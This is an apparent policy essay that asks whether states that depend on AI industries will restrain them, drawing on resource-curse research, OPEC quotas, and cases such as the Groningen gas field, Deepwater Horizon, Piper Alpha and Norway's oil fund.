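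The most obvious objection to comparing AI with oil is that AI needs engineers. An AI industry requires universities, immigration and pleasant cities, so a government that lives off it has to keep investing in people. Oil also needs engineers, but in Beblawi's account the Gulf states became rentier states because the industry needed so few workers. The objection looks sound for chipmaking today, but it will fail if AI comes to do the engineers' work. Either way, it has little bearing on restraint, because well-paid engineers who own shares in their employer have plenty of bargaining power but not much reason to use it in favour of a limit on their own industry.

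A related objection is that AI income depends on trade and trust. Trade doesn't distinguish AI from oil, since Karl holds that the full resource curse appears only when a country sells its oil abroad. Trust does to some extent, because a refinery can test a barrel of crude before using it, while a hospital that buys an AI model has to rely on the developer and perhaps on the developer's government. That gives an exporting state a commercial reason to require testing. But customers pay for the kinds of safety they can see. In Tsoy's model, a provider profits from investments that prevent failures such as bad legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot, and catastrophic risk is deliberately outside the model's scope. Markets could produce polite and reliable models without doing much to prevent a disaster that would also hit non-customers.

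Finally, private firms hold the income from AI, whereas Beblawi's rentier governments received the oil money themselves. Drago and Laine answer that states will get it through corporate tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, accept the comparison with rentier states but doubt that states will collect the tax, because multinational companies can move ownership of their software to affiliates in low-tax countries. They propose taxing AI where people use it. The objection largely succeeds as a criticism of the analogy, but its implications for restraint are less clear. A treasury that collects little from AI loses little by limiting it. But a firm that can move its profits may also be able to move some of its research, and a government that believes a threat to leave will count the loss of the whole industry among the consequences of restraint. The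 threat is more believable from a model developer than from a chipmaker, whose finished plants are almost as hard to move as an oil field.

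## Cross-country statistics from oil-exporting states

Oil exporters are probably the best-studied states that depend on a single industry. Most of the research is about whether natural resources slow growth or keep dictators in power, rather than whether a government will restrain the industry. It is still useful for AI because it helps identify which features of oil cause these problems. The closest comparison is climate policy, where an exporter has to decide whether to limit a product that harms people everywhere.

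### Do resources slow growth?

*Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (Sachs and Warner, 1997) compared countries' exports of farm products, minerals and fuels in 1970, as a share of GDP, with their growth over the next 20 years. In the paper's simplest regression, which controlled only for initial income, countries with a share one standard deviation higher (16 percentage points of GDP) grew an average of 1.51 percentage points a year more slowly. The smallest effect in the paper was 0.62 points. Over 20 years, these effects would leave an economy 12% to 26% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

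When Sachs and Warner dropped 11 oil exporters from a sample of 71 countries, the estimate barely changed, so oil did not account for the result. However, the sample already excluded several of the slowest-growing oil states because they lacked data.

Sachs and Warner favoured an explanation known as Dutch disease, the decline of other export industries when a boom in one raises wages and the value of the currency. Oil employs few people, but the money it brings in raises demand for things a country can't import, such as buildings and haircuts, and workers and capital leave manufacturing to supply them. This slows growth in the long run only if manufacturing is special in some way, for example if firms learn by producing and their knowledge spreads to others. Sachs and Warner admit that the evidence for this is somewhat speculative.

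If the paper is right, a chip boom should be much less harmful than an oil boom, because making chips is manufacturing. Korea and Taiwan appear in the paper as resource-poor countries that grew faster than almost all others. Taiwan now has one symptom of Dutch disease, the decline of its other exports, but its workers are moving into an industry where they can learn a lot.

### Dependence and abundance

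Resource exports divided by GDP measures how much a country depends on resources, not how much it has. Suppose a country exports $10 billion of copper and has a GDP of $100 billion. If a civil war closes most of its factories and GDP falls to $40 billion, its dependence on copper rises from 10% to 25%, even though its copper exports haven't changed. A regression on many such countries would show a correlation between dependence and poor growth, even if war had caused both.

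*The Resource Curse Revisited and Revised* (Brunnschweiler and Bulte, 2008) measured resource abundance separately from dependence, using World Bank estimates of the value of each country's underground minerals and fuels. It also treated dependence as partly determined by politics and institutions. In its estimates, dependence had no effect on growth and abundance was associated with faster growth and better institutions, so the paper called the resource curse a red herring.

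In *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"*, van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010) traced a serious flaw in Brunnschweiler and Bulte's measure of abundance to the World Bank's method. For its 2000 figures, the bank assumed that every deposit would last another 20 years, so it valued a country's reserves at 18.3 times its current resource income, regardless of how much was in the ground. Brunnschweiler and Bulte had also accidentally used the wrong GDP series. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke corrected this and used estimates of physical reserves to isolate the part of resource exports that comes from geology. They found neither a curse nor a blessing on average.

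They did find an indirect effect. Resource exports raised growth in stable countries but made volatile countries more volatile, which harmed growth. Income from chips is volatile, like income from oil, as South Korea's tax revenue shows. This volatility could also affect a government's willingness to restrain the industry, since the government can find reasons to delay a limit both in a slump, when companies are weak, and in a boom, when it is spending the revenue.

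Comparing countries' AI laws with their AI industries raises the same problem of cause and effect. If countries with large AI industries had weaker safety laws, the industry might have weakened the laws, or weak laws might have attracted the industry. Researchers who study oil can partly avoid this problem because laws don't determine how much oil a country has underground, but chips and models have no equivalent of oil reserves.

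### Institutions

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, tried to explain why Norway and Botswana did well out of their resources while Nigeria and Zambia did badly. In their model, entrepreneurs choose between running a business and grabbing a share of the resource income. Where courts are weak and officials corrupt, grabbing pays better, and each entrepreneur who switches leaves the remaining businesses with fewer customers and lower profits. More resources can then make the whole country poorer. Where institutions favour producers, nobody gains by switching to grabbing, so extra resource income makes the country richer.

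To test this, they took Sachs and Warner's data for 87 countries and scored each country's institutions from 0 to 1. The score averages five indexes: the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk that the government will seize property, and the risk that it will break contracts. They estimated the effect of the resource share on yearly growth between 1965 and 1990 as

$$-14.34 + 15.40 \times \text{institutional quality}$$

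In a country with an institutional quality score of 0.5, extra resource exports worth 10% of national income would reduce growth by about 0.66 percentage points a year. With Ireland's score of 0.83, they would reduce it by 0.16 points. The effect disappears at 0.93, a level that 15 of the 87 countries reached, including Norway, Canada, Australia and the United States. When Mehlum and colleagues used mineral production instead of resource exports, the harm in countries with weak institutions was larger, but the same calculation puts the threshold at 0.60, so the harm would disappear in many more countries.

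A country scores high on the index partly because companies there can trust the government to leave their property alone and honour its contracts. This reputation helps growth, but a government that has it may be no more willing than others to impose a costly limit on its largest industry, and the industry may even hold it to earlier promises. The index therefore doesn't show that states with good institutions will be able to restrain AI.

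Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2016) combined 605 estimates from 43 studies in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, a meta-analysis of growth regressions. About 40% of the papers found a negative effect, 40% no effect and 20% a positive one. After allowing for differences in method and for a possible preference among journals for striking results, the meta-analysis found weak overall support for the resource curse. Results depended heavily on whether a study accounted for institutions and investment, which resources it covered, and whether it measured resource dependence or abundance.

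In an earlier version of the same work, based on 402 estimates, Havranek and colleagues report an average partial correlation of −0.07 between resources and growth. Squaring this gives about 0.005, so resources account for roughly half a per cent of the variation in growth that the studies' other variables leave unexplained. Oil did less harm than diamonds and precious metals, which are easier to steal. A larger meta-analysis, Dauvin and Guerreiro's *The Paradox of Plenty*, covers 1,419 estimates from 69 studies and finds a resource curse only in developing countries.

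This evidence gives little reason to think that chips will ruin the economies of Korea, Taiwan or the Netherlands. But a government can be reluctant to restrain an industry because the industry has made the country rich, so the absence of a growth curse is no reason to expect the government to restrain it.

### Democracy, and who owns the rent

The political version of the resource curse has held up better. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more fuel exports relative to GDP were less democratic, both inside and outside the Middle East. His later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), describes robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

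Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, though, and a researcher can't measure all of them. Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that these unmeasured differences could explain the whole pattern. They built data sets going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past, controlling for changes that affected all countries in the same year. If oil undermines democracy, growing dependence on it should make a country less democratic or keep it from democratising when it otherwise would have, but Haber and Menaldo found neither effect.

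Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reexamined these data and models after splitting the period, and concluded that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s but that there has been a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. An average over a long period can hide a recent effect. If oil had no influence on democracy for 170 years and then lowered a country's score by one point for 30 years, the average effect over the two centuries would be only 0.15 points.

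Andersen and Ross attribute the change to ownership. Until the 1970s, foreign companies pumped most of the developing world's oil and took much of the rent. Governments then took over the industry and began to collect the rent themselves. Mahdavi (2014) counts 45 nationalisations of oil industries since the 1930s, with a wave in the 1970s. If this explanation is right, oil affects a country's politics mainly through rent that reaches the ruler, who can spend it on supporters, police or low taxes without asking anyone's consent. Oil reserves and exports would have little effect on their own.

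But the price of oil also shot up in the 1970s, within a few years of the change in ownership, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, raise the possibility that the political curse exists only in certain places or periods, such as the years after that price rise. They point out that the United States and Canada grew rich on resources in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and stayed democratic.

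If state ownership of oil caused the political curse, today's AI exporters should largely escape it, because private companies own nearly all of the chip and model industries. If a sudden increase in revenue caused it, Korea's chip windfall is a closer parallel to oil, although Korea is a democracy and the firmest findings are about how long dictatorships survive.

### Fossil fuels and climate policy

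Governments that depend on fossil fuels or AI face a similar problem. The producing country gets the income, but the harm spreads across the world, and one country's restraint removes only part of it. Climate damage is more gradual and far less uncertain than the disasters people fear from AI, which should make restraint easier for oil exporters than for AI exporters.

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target for limiting emissions. Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum (2020), in *The domestic politics of international climate commitments*, looked for the causes of ambitious targets in data on 170 countries. Targets tended to be more ambitious in countries that were more democratic or more vulnerable to climate change, and less ambitious in countries with higher GDP or higher coal rents. Van Coppenolle (2025), who reviews this research, notes that the study measured ambition by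 the warming in 2100 that a pledge implies, and that gaps in the data left between 38 and 149 countries in each regression.

The signs for coal and vulnerability match the simple model of restraint, in which coal rents raise the cost of a limit and vulnerability raises the loss from doing nothing. But the model also implies that small countries should see little point in restraint, because their own cuts hardly affect the climate, and many vulnerable countries are small. Their pledges may be partly meant to put pressure on large emitters. Pledges are also easier to make than binding laws, so these regressions may reflect what governments are willing to promise more than what they will do. Haber and Menaldo's objection applies here too, since the regressions compare different countries with one another.

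Tørstad and colleagues report the effect for coal, but oil might be different because a Paris target covers only emissions inside a country's borders. Emissions from exported oil count toward the country that burns it, so Norway can switch to electric cars while it continues to sell oil abroad. An oil exporter can therefore adopt an ambitious target and lose very little of its main income. To find out whether dependence weakens restraint, researchers need to study limits that would reduce the industry's sales.

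Fuel taxes reduce sales, at least domestically. *Why Do Governments Tax or Subsidize Fossil Fuels?* (Mahdavi, Martinez-Alvarez and Ross, 2020) found little net change in these taxes worldwide between 2003 and 2015, despite the climate diplomacy of those years. Income and fossil-fuel wealth explained most of the differences between countries. The paper concludes that governments set these taxes according to their need for revenue, and that environmental commitments have little effect.

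Martinez-Alvarez, Hazlett and Mahdavi (2022) found that political leadership has limited impact on fossil fuel taxes and subsidies. Reforms do happen, but they are hard to predict and often don't last. In another paper, Mahdavi, Ross and Evelyn Simoni argue that subsidy reforms have become more fragile. In an interview for Resources, *Understanding Fossil Fuel Subsidies around the World with Paasha Mahdavi*, Mahdavi suggests that reforms last longer when governments credibly promise to spend more on things like health in return.

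These findings are not strong evidence that dependence weakens restraint, because cheap fuel at home does not help an oil exporter's industry. If the world price is $70 a barrel and the government sells oil to its own citizens for $20, it gives up $50 on every barrel it could have exported. A government that cared only about oil income would tax domestic fuel heavily and sell the rest abroad. Exporters keep fuel cheap mainly to share the oil money with their citizens, as rentier theory predicts, and they find it hard to stop once people expect it.

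The fuel studies support the narrower conclusion that governments adopt a restraint more readily when it raises money they need. Countries without oil have taxed petrol for decades, which has benefited the climate even though this was seldom the purpose. Governments could come to tax the use of AI for the same reason. By this logic, those least likely to do so are the ones that already collect ample revenue from chips.

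### Exporters at the climate conferences

International negotiations test the exporters more directly, because an agreement to burn less oil would reduce their sales. During the UN climate conference in Dubai in December 2023, OPEC's secretary general, Haitham Al Ghais, wrote to member governments urging them to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels instead of emissions. Unlike a limit on fuels, a limit on emissions would let exporters keep selling oil if the carbon were captured. The conference, chaired by the United Arab Emirates, finally called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", which was weaker than the phase-out many countries wanted but stronger than OPEC's leadership had been willing to accept.

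At the 2025 UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil, more than 80 countries asked for a roadmap for the transition away from fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia and Russia were among those opposed, and the final decision left the roadmap out. The talks work by consensus, so a few exporters can block what most countries want. An AI treaty that needed the agreement of every state with a large AI industry would have the same weakness.

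Dependence alone did not determine which side a country took, however. Colombia exports both coal and oil, yet it helped lead the group that wanted the roadmap. This suggests that a government's convictions can outweigh its dependence on exports, at least in a negotiation, where taking a position is easier than closing a mine.

AI exporters would probably distinguish rules on AI use from caps on computing power, much as oil exporters distinguish limits on emissions from limits on fuels. Rules on use allow chip sales to continue. A state that depends on chip exports could therefore sincerely support strict rules on use and still oppose a cap, so its general statements about AI safety would be weak evidence of how it would vote on a cap.

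### How OPEC members kept their own limits

OPEC's production quotas are the best-known attempt by oil exporters to jointly limit their output. They are meant to raise the oil price, so they should be easier to agree on than a safety limit that costs money. Even so, each member earns more by breaking its quota while the others keep theirs.

Suppose ten equal members each sell 10 barrels at a price of $1, and that every 1% cut in total supply raises the price by 2%. If all ten cut their output by 10%, each sells 9 barrels at $1.20 and earns $10.80 instead of $10. If one member secretly keeps selling 10 barrels, total supply falls by only 9% and the price rises to $1.18. That member earns $11.80, and the other nine earn $10.62 each. Since every member can do this calculation, the agreement tends to fail.

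OPEC's record fits this well. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Colgan (2014) ran four statistical tests and found that OPEC had little or no effect on how much its members produced. He calls the idea that it is a cartel a "rational myth". By his count, output exceeded the quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009.

In *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?*, Levi notes that there is little agreement about whether OPEC membership makes a country hold back oil. The economists John Asker, Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker studied data from 1970 to 2014 on 13,248 oil fields, nearly all of the world's. According to Site Selection's *Cause and Cartel Effect*, they conclude that OPEC pushed production towards fields where oil is more expensive to extract. In a competitive market, the oil that is cheapest to extract would be produced first, and much of it belongs to OPEC members.

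The breach rate can't show whether quotas restrain production, because a country can exceed its quota and still pump less than it would have without one. A member with a quota of 9 million barrels a day that pumps 9.5 million has held back if it would otherwise have pumped 12 million. The disagreement is about that last number, which nobody can observe. Some members with large reserves might also hold back without a quota, because they are big enough to move the price alone, and the quotas would then get credit for restraint that would have happened anyway.

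The OPEC comparison fits some parts of the AI supply chain better than others. OPEC members all sell the same product, so when one cuts back, another can fill the gap. American and Chinese model developers are similar, since a customer who can't buy from one can often buy from the other. If their governments agreed to slow down, each would be tempted to let its own companies continue.

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea mostly sell things that are useful only in combination. If ASML stopped delivering its most advanced machines, Taiwan could not make up for it by building more chip plants. Each of these states could also punish another for breaking an agreement by withholding something it needs, whereas Saudi Arabia can't stop Iraq's wells by refusing to supply a part. Joint restraint should therefore be easier to enforce among the holders of chokepoints than it has been among oil exporters.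 (It may be no easier to agree on in the first place.)

States also have a reason to comply with a limit on dangerous AI that oil exporters never had to comply with quotas, because a state that breaks the limit raises the chance of a disaster that would hit it too. An OPEC member that overproduces risks a somewhat lower oil price. How strongly the risk of disaster motivates a government depends on how far it believes in the danger.

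### From oil to chips and models

In most large oil exporters, the state owns the oil, so a limit that cuts the industry's income by $1 billion takes close to $1 billion from the budget. If private companies earn the money and pay 25% of it in tax, the treasury loses $250 million and the shareholders lose the rest. Private ownership therefore makes the government less dependent on the industry, but it creates a group of owners with a strong reason to lobby against limits. Cross-country studies of oil can't show how strong the effect of this lobbying is, because in most of their cases since the 1970s the same government has both owned and regulated the industry.

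On Andersen and Ross's account, AI-exporting countries today look more like oil countries before the nationalisations, except that many of the companies are domestic and their owners can vote. They would look more like oil countries after the nationalisations if their governments bought large shares in AI companies, an option the Congressional Research Service has examined for the United States.

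Governments could nationalise oil fields, and had little to fear from regulating them, because the fields couldn't move. Oil statistics therefore contain almost no information about how governments respond when an industry threatens to relocate, and they could understate how much dependence affects AI policy, particularly policy on models.

Oil production employs few people, so exporters share the money through cheap fuel and public jobs, and these are the benefits voters defend. Coal mining employs far more people for the rent it earns, which may be one reason coal rents in particular were associated with weaker climate pledges. Chipmaking is closer to coal because it has a large workforce whose wages would suffer under a limit on AI, though its engineers could find other work more easily than miners can.

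Even with good measures of all this, a researcher could not run the same regressions for AI. The studies in the earlier version of Havranek and colleagues' paper used 165 observations and about six explanatory variables on average. Only a handful of countries depend heavily on the AI supply chain, and they differ in ownership, size and political system all at once. Better evidence on how dependence affects restraint has to come from studying how individual governments made decisions about industries they both regulated and depended on.

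## Case histories: governments that earned money from what they regulated

The Dutch state earned money for sixty years from the Groningen gas field in the northern Netherlands, and for about half that time it knew that the extraction was causing earthquakes. No other case of a government choosing between an industry's income and people's safety is as well documented. *Groningers before Gas*, the 2023 report of the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen, draws on 631,500 digital documents and 69 public hearings with witnesses under oath. It contains direct evidence of what officials knew and wanted, which cross-country statistics on oil exporters can't provide.

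### Groningen gas and the Dutch budget

The state was a partner of Shell and ExxonMobil, whose joint company NAM extracted the gas. Their agreements had a single aim, to get as much value as possible out of the field. Shell calculated that the field brought the state €363 billion. In 1985 Dutch gas revenue equalled 5% of the economy. The money went into general spending, and the committee calls it the financial basis of the Dutch welfare state. One ministry, Economic Affairs, was responsible for the revenue, the gas supply and the safety of residents, and its officials also sat on the partnership's boards.

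For a long time the danger looked small. NAM denied until 1993 that gas extraction caused earthquakes. After that, the companies and the government came to assume that no earthquake could exceed magnitude 3.9, which would crack walls but do little more. On 16 August 2012 a magnitude 3.6 earthquake, the strongest in Groningen so far, struck near the village of Huizinge. Earthquakes from gas extraction are shallow, and the soft soil there can amplify the shaking. This one shook the ground as hard as the natural earthquake of magnitude 5.8 at Roermond, in the south of the country, in 1992.

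The mining inspectorate, State Supervision of Mines, reexamined the data and concluded that stronger earthquakes were possible, but that nobody could say how strong. In January 2013 it advised the government to cut production as much and as quickly as was realistic.

Production rose instead, to 54 billion cubic metres in 2013, well above previous years. GasTerra, the company that sold the gas, treated the legal maximum as a sales target and offered its staff bonuses for getting close to it. It had told the ministry in late 2012 that other gas, diluted with nitrogen to suit Dutch boilers, could replace 20 billion cubic metres a year, and that 27 billion from Groningen would be enough for a secure supply. Officials did not pass this on to their minister, Henk Kamp, who responded to the inspectorate's advice by ordering more studies. In May 2013 GasTerra told the ministry that a cold spring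 was pushing output up and that it could still intervene, but officials let it carry on. GasTerra's supervisory board, which included a government representative, later gave the year's sales performance ten out of ten.

The ministry usually defended production by pointing to people's need for gas in winter, but on GasTerra's own figures that need could justify only half of what the field produced in 2013.

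The budget's influence was more explicit the following year. Kamp proposed a cap of 40 billion cubic metres, on the inspectorate's advice. The finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, wanted more gas because European rules limited the budget deficit, and the cabinet settled on 42.5 billion. The extra 2.5 billion cubic metres was worth roughly €500 million at the time. When warm weather then reduced demand, Kamp stressed to GasTerra that the budget needed the planned revenue, and GasTerra looked for more buyers. The state's need for money also delayed an investment that would have made it less dependent on the field. In 2016 the finance ministry declined to spend €500 million on a nitrogen plant that would have made deeper cuts easier, and left the decision to the next cabinet.

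Dijsselbloem told the inquiry that the evidence behind the inspectorate's advice had not impressed him. He may have been sincere, since the science was uncertain. But the memos that Kamp received in early 2013 emphasized that uncertainty and left out the options for producing less gas. Dependence seems to have affected the government's estimate of the danger as well as the weight it gave to the money.

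### What closed the field

| Date | What happened | Billion cubic metres a year |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2012 | GasTerra estimates what a secure supply requires | 27 |
| 2013 | Actual output, after the advice to cut | 54 |
| 2014 | The cabinet's first cap | 42.5 |
| 2017 | The highest administrative court rejects the minister's plan for the next five years | 21.6 |
| 2018 | The cabinet expects to be below this level by 2022 | 12 |
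| October 2022 | Cap for the year | 2.8 |
| October 2023 | Extraction stops | 0 |

Neither the inspectorate's advice nor a 2015 report by the Dutch Safety Board, an independent investigator, brought output down by itself. According to Fox Business' *Report says Dutch authorities, energy companies put gas revenues ahead*, the board found that the government and the companies had put production before people's safety. Thousands of residents marched with torches in 2016, 2017 and 2018. The committee found that neither the report nor the marches substantially changed how the partnership worked.

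The courts did more to limit extraction. Local authorities and residents' groups appealed against the minister's production plans, and in November 2015 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, set a lower limit than he had. In 2017 it overturned another plan because he had not properly weighed residents' safety. The same year another court ordered prosecutors to investigate whether NAM was criminally liable for the damage. The committee calls this a game changer, because Shell and ExxonMobil no longer wanted NAM to be responsible for the consequences of extraction. Both companies already had plans to end extraction when an earthquake of magnitude 3.4 struck Zeerijp in January 2018 and a new minister, Eric Wiebes, proposed to close the field.

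By then closing the gas field had also become much cheaper. The state's gas revenue had fallen from €15.3 billion in 2013 to €3.2 billion in 2017, while the economy had recovered and the bill for damaged houses was growing. One official told the inquiry that Wiebes wanted calculations showing that a faster closure would save money, to help him persuade the finance minister. Lower gas prices caused part of the fall in revenue, but earlier production cuts also contributed, so each cut that the courts forced on the government reduced the revenue it could lose from the next one.

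The Dutch government kept to the decision in 2022, even though gas prices soared when Russia reduced its supplies to Europe and the government faced pressure to reopen the field. It capped extraction at 2.8 billion cubic metres for the year, according to Today in the Markets' *Dutch gasfield that caused earthquakes earned oil majors billions* (2023), which reports that about 450 billion cubic metres remain in the ground. At 30 cents per cubic metre, a modest price for 2022, this gas would sell for €135 billion. Extraction stopped on 1 October 2023, and a law closed the field permanently in April 2024.

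Groningen shows that a state can give up a great deal of money for safety, but it took eleven years after the Huizinge earthquake, and much of the pressure came from people outside the government. They had advantages that opponents of AI development may lack. Residents had made more than 267,000 damage claims by the end of 2022, and owners of cracked houses can go to court, whereas people who fear a future AI disaster can't yet show a judge any damage from it. The earthquakes also served as a long series of warnings, and none of them killed anyone directly. If AI causes smaller accidents before a large one, courts and voters might react in a similar way, but they would not have time to do so if the first accident were catastrophic.

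### The Minerals Management Service

The American government also earned money from offshore oil, but depended on the money far less. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), a bureau of the Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and enforced the safety rules. Even in the boom year of 2008, it collected about $23 billion, less than 1% of federal revenue.

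On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, appointed by President Obama, traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. It also concluded that political demand for lease revenue and industry demand for faster permits had often pushed the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), to put drilling ahead of safety.

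It reports that MMS tried under several administrations to make companies run a documented system for managing safety, but industry opposition delayed this until September 2010, five months after the explosion. MMS also wanted companies to report more accidents, but gave up when the White House budget office agreed with the industry that this would cost too much. The bureau's budget for leasing and regulation stagnated or fell over two decades while deep-water production boomed. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chair, described the result as "revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

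Christopher Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, gives reasons to doubt that revenue was the main problem. The employees who collected the money worked in Colorado, far from the engineers and inspectors near the Gulf, and the two groups had trouble even sharing data. For most of MMS's existence its critics in Congress complained that it collected too little. In 1995 Congress actually waived royalties on many new deep-water leases in order to encourage drilling, an odd thing to do for a government intent on revenue. (Some of the money probably came back, since companies rushed to buy the leases.)

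Carrigan puts more weight on what politicians and the public wanted. Between 1982 and 1995, MMS employees testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt with regulation. Between 1996 and 2009 they testified at one, which was mostly about drilling on land. In Gallup's polls, Americans strongly preferred environmental protection over economic growth in 1990, but by early 2010 they preferred growth by 15 percentage points. If Carrigan is right, a government can be lax with an industry because people want its product, even when the industry brings in little money. The same could happen with AI in countries that buy chips and models without making either.

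Graham's and Carrigan's explanations are compatible. The commission also mentions pressure to expand drilling, and royalties may have given MMS one more reason to go along with it. But the case is weaker evidence than Groningen that revenue itself reduces restraint, because nobody has found an American official asking for more drilling to balance the budget, as the Dutch finance minister did with gas.

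After the disaster, the government imposed a six-month moratorium on new deep-water drilling. It lifted the moratorium about six weeks early, under pressure from the industry and the affected states, but stricter safety rules delayed the first new permit until February 2011, about nine months after the pause began. By June 2012 the Obama administration had opened most of the country's known offshore resources to leasing.

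### Splitting the regulator, and putting it back together

The most visible reform split MMS into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. The Congressional Research Service's *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* notes that investigators had found conflicts of interest at MMS before the spill. The best-known involved staff who accepted gifts from oil companies. The argument that the bureau's three duties conflicted became prominent only after the spill. Carrigan finds that most earlier proposals in Congress would have kept the duties together or combined them with others.

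He also finds that the division changed little in practice. The revenue office had already worked separately. The new leasing and safety bureaus stayed in the same New Orleans office and used the same computer systems, and a task force listed 49 ways they depended on each other. The commission's proposal went further. It wanted an independent safety agency within the department, with its own legal powers from Congress, a director serving a fixed term of five or six years, and funding from industry fees.

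The secretary of the interior had divided MMS by order, so a later secretary could reverse the division by order. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order of 10 July 2026, merged the leasing and safety bureaus again but left revenue collection separate. The order argues that companies' operational failures caused the 2010 disaster, that the two bureaus duplicated each other's work, and that all the safety rules adopted since the disaster remain in force. It also says the merger will help the administration pursue "energy dominance".

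The first argument is right about the immediate causes but leaves out the commission's criticism of MMS. The Office of Rep. Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* reports that Democratic lawmakers asked Congress's audit office to examine the merger of the two bureaus, which the administration has combined with a proposal to cut their staff by 20%. It is too early to know whether safety will suffer. If Carrigan is right that the split changed little, undoing it may also change little, and the staff cuts would matter more.

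### Piper Alpha

Britain made the same kind of change two decades earlier. On 6 July 1988 a gas leak on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. At the time, the Department of Energy both promoted oil production and enforced offshore safety. In 1980 an official committee under J. H. Burgoyne had recommended keeping this arrangement, over the objections of its two trade-union members. In *The Other Price of Britain's Oil* (1982), the criminologist W. G. Carson argued that governments had let safety lag in the 1970s because they wanted oil quickly to repair the country's finances.

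In 1990, Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that the department's inspections had been too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. An inspector had visited it the month before the disaster. Cullen recommended moving offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which regulated workplaces on land, and the government did so in 1991. He also recommended that every operator produce a safety case, a document that identifies the major hazards on its installation and demonstrates that they are under control. The inspector then tests the company's reasoning instead of checking equipment against a list.

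Much of Cullen's case for the transfer was about competence. The Health and Safety Executive had more experience with major hazards, and the Department of Energy had too few inspectors. The disaster is therefore not clear proof that the ministry neglected safety for money. The transfer changed the staff and the method of regulation as well as the body in charge, so any later improvement could have come from any of these changes.

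The timing resembles the Dutch case. Britain's oil revenue fell from a peak of about £12 billion in 1984–85 to a little over £2 billion in 1990–91, after the oil price collapsed. The government had relatively little revenue at stake when it moved responsibility for safety to a more independent regulator. The deaths of 167 people would probably have forced a change anyway, but nobody can tell from this case whether a government earning £12 billion a year would have accepted it as readily.

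The new rules were expensive for the companies but did not limit how much oil they could sell, and British production reached a record in 1999. At Groningen, by contrast, better valves or inspections could not have made extraction safe, because removing the gas was what moved the ground. Worker safety is usually compatible with high output and even protects it, since fires stop production. Workers also have unions and are easy to identify. A state's good record on worker safety is therefore weak evidence of whether it would ever tell the industry to produce less.

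A duty to test AI models and document their dangers resembles the safety case required of offshore oil and gas operators. The offshore record suggests that dependent states can accept such a duty, though they have tended to do so after people died. A cap on computing power or a halt to training is more like closing the Groningen gas field.

### Norway

Norway is the strongest challenge to the idea that good institutions solve the problem. Oil and gas make up about a fifth of its economy and more than half of its exports of goods, and the state owns most of Equinor, the largest producer. Norway also has strong unions, a respected civil service and two arrangements that other countries often want to copy.

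Norway did not create a separate safety regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority, until 2004. Before then, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, founded in 1972, both managed the country's oil resources and supervised safety. For much of that time, it answered to one ministry for oil resources and another for safety. After the Alexander L. Kielland platform capsized in 1980, killing 123 people, Norway tightened its rules and made companies responsible for showing that they controlled their own risks. Norway thus built much of its reputation for safe drilling while one agency held both duties, which suggests that separate agencies may matter less than separate ministers or strong unions.

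Having a separate safety regulator has not ensured strict enforcement in Norway. The country's Auditor General reported in 2019 that the Petroleum Safety Authority's supervision had limited effect in several of the cases the audit examined, and that the authority did not always use its stronger powers when companies failed to correct problems.

The other arrangement is the oil fund, which receives the state's net income from oil and gas and invests it abroad. The government withdraws money from the fund to cover the gap in the rest of its budget. Under a spending rule dating from 2001, withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected real return, now estimated at 3% a year. If a safety rule reduced the state's oil income by 100 billion kroner in one year, the fund would be 100 billion smaller, and the government would have about 3 billion less to spend each year from then on. Without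 the fund, it would have to make up the full 100 billion immediately. The Dutch cabinet faced this problem on a smaller scale in 2014, because it spent its gas income as it came in.

Norway's fund has not made it willing to wind down its oil industry, even though the fund should remove much of the pressure that a finance minister feels before the next budget. The country keeps looking for more oil, and in January 2025 it offered companies 53 new production licences in one of its yearly licensing rounds.

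Several things could explain this. The fund protects the budget but does nothing for the workers, suppliers and coastal towns that live off the industry. The country would still lose the full 100 billion over time, and a patient government should care about that as much as a hurried one. Norwegian governments also argue that if they produced less, other countries would produce more, so the climate would gain little. In the earlier model, this means that $a$, the part of the risk that one state's restraint removes, is small, so even a state with no budget pressure could refuse to act.

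Norway does restrain its oil industry where its own action is effective. It has taxed carbon emissions from offshore production since 1991, and for many years its parties have kept the waters off the Lofoten islands, an important fishing area, closed to drilling. The damage from a spill there would be local, so Norway gets the whole benefit of preventing it. This suggests that a savings fund can help a government afford AI safety restraints it already considers worthwhile, but can't make one state's restraint more effective.

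### What a separate regulator can do

The Dutch inspectorate gave the right advice within six months of Huizinge, even though it belonged to the same ministry as the officials selling the gas. DutchNews' *Public safety downplayed for profits in Groningen gas fields* (2015) reports that the Dutch Safety Board criticised the inspectorate for not being independent enough. More independence might have produced the advice sooner, but the cabinet did not follow the advice it had in 2013. The whole cabinet needed the revenue, and would still have needed it if the inspectorate had moved to another ministry.

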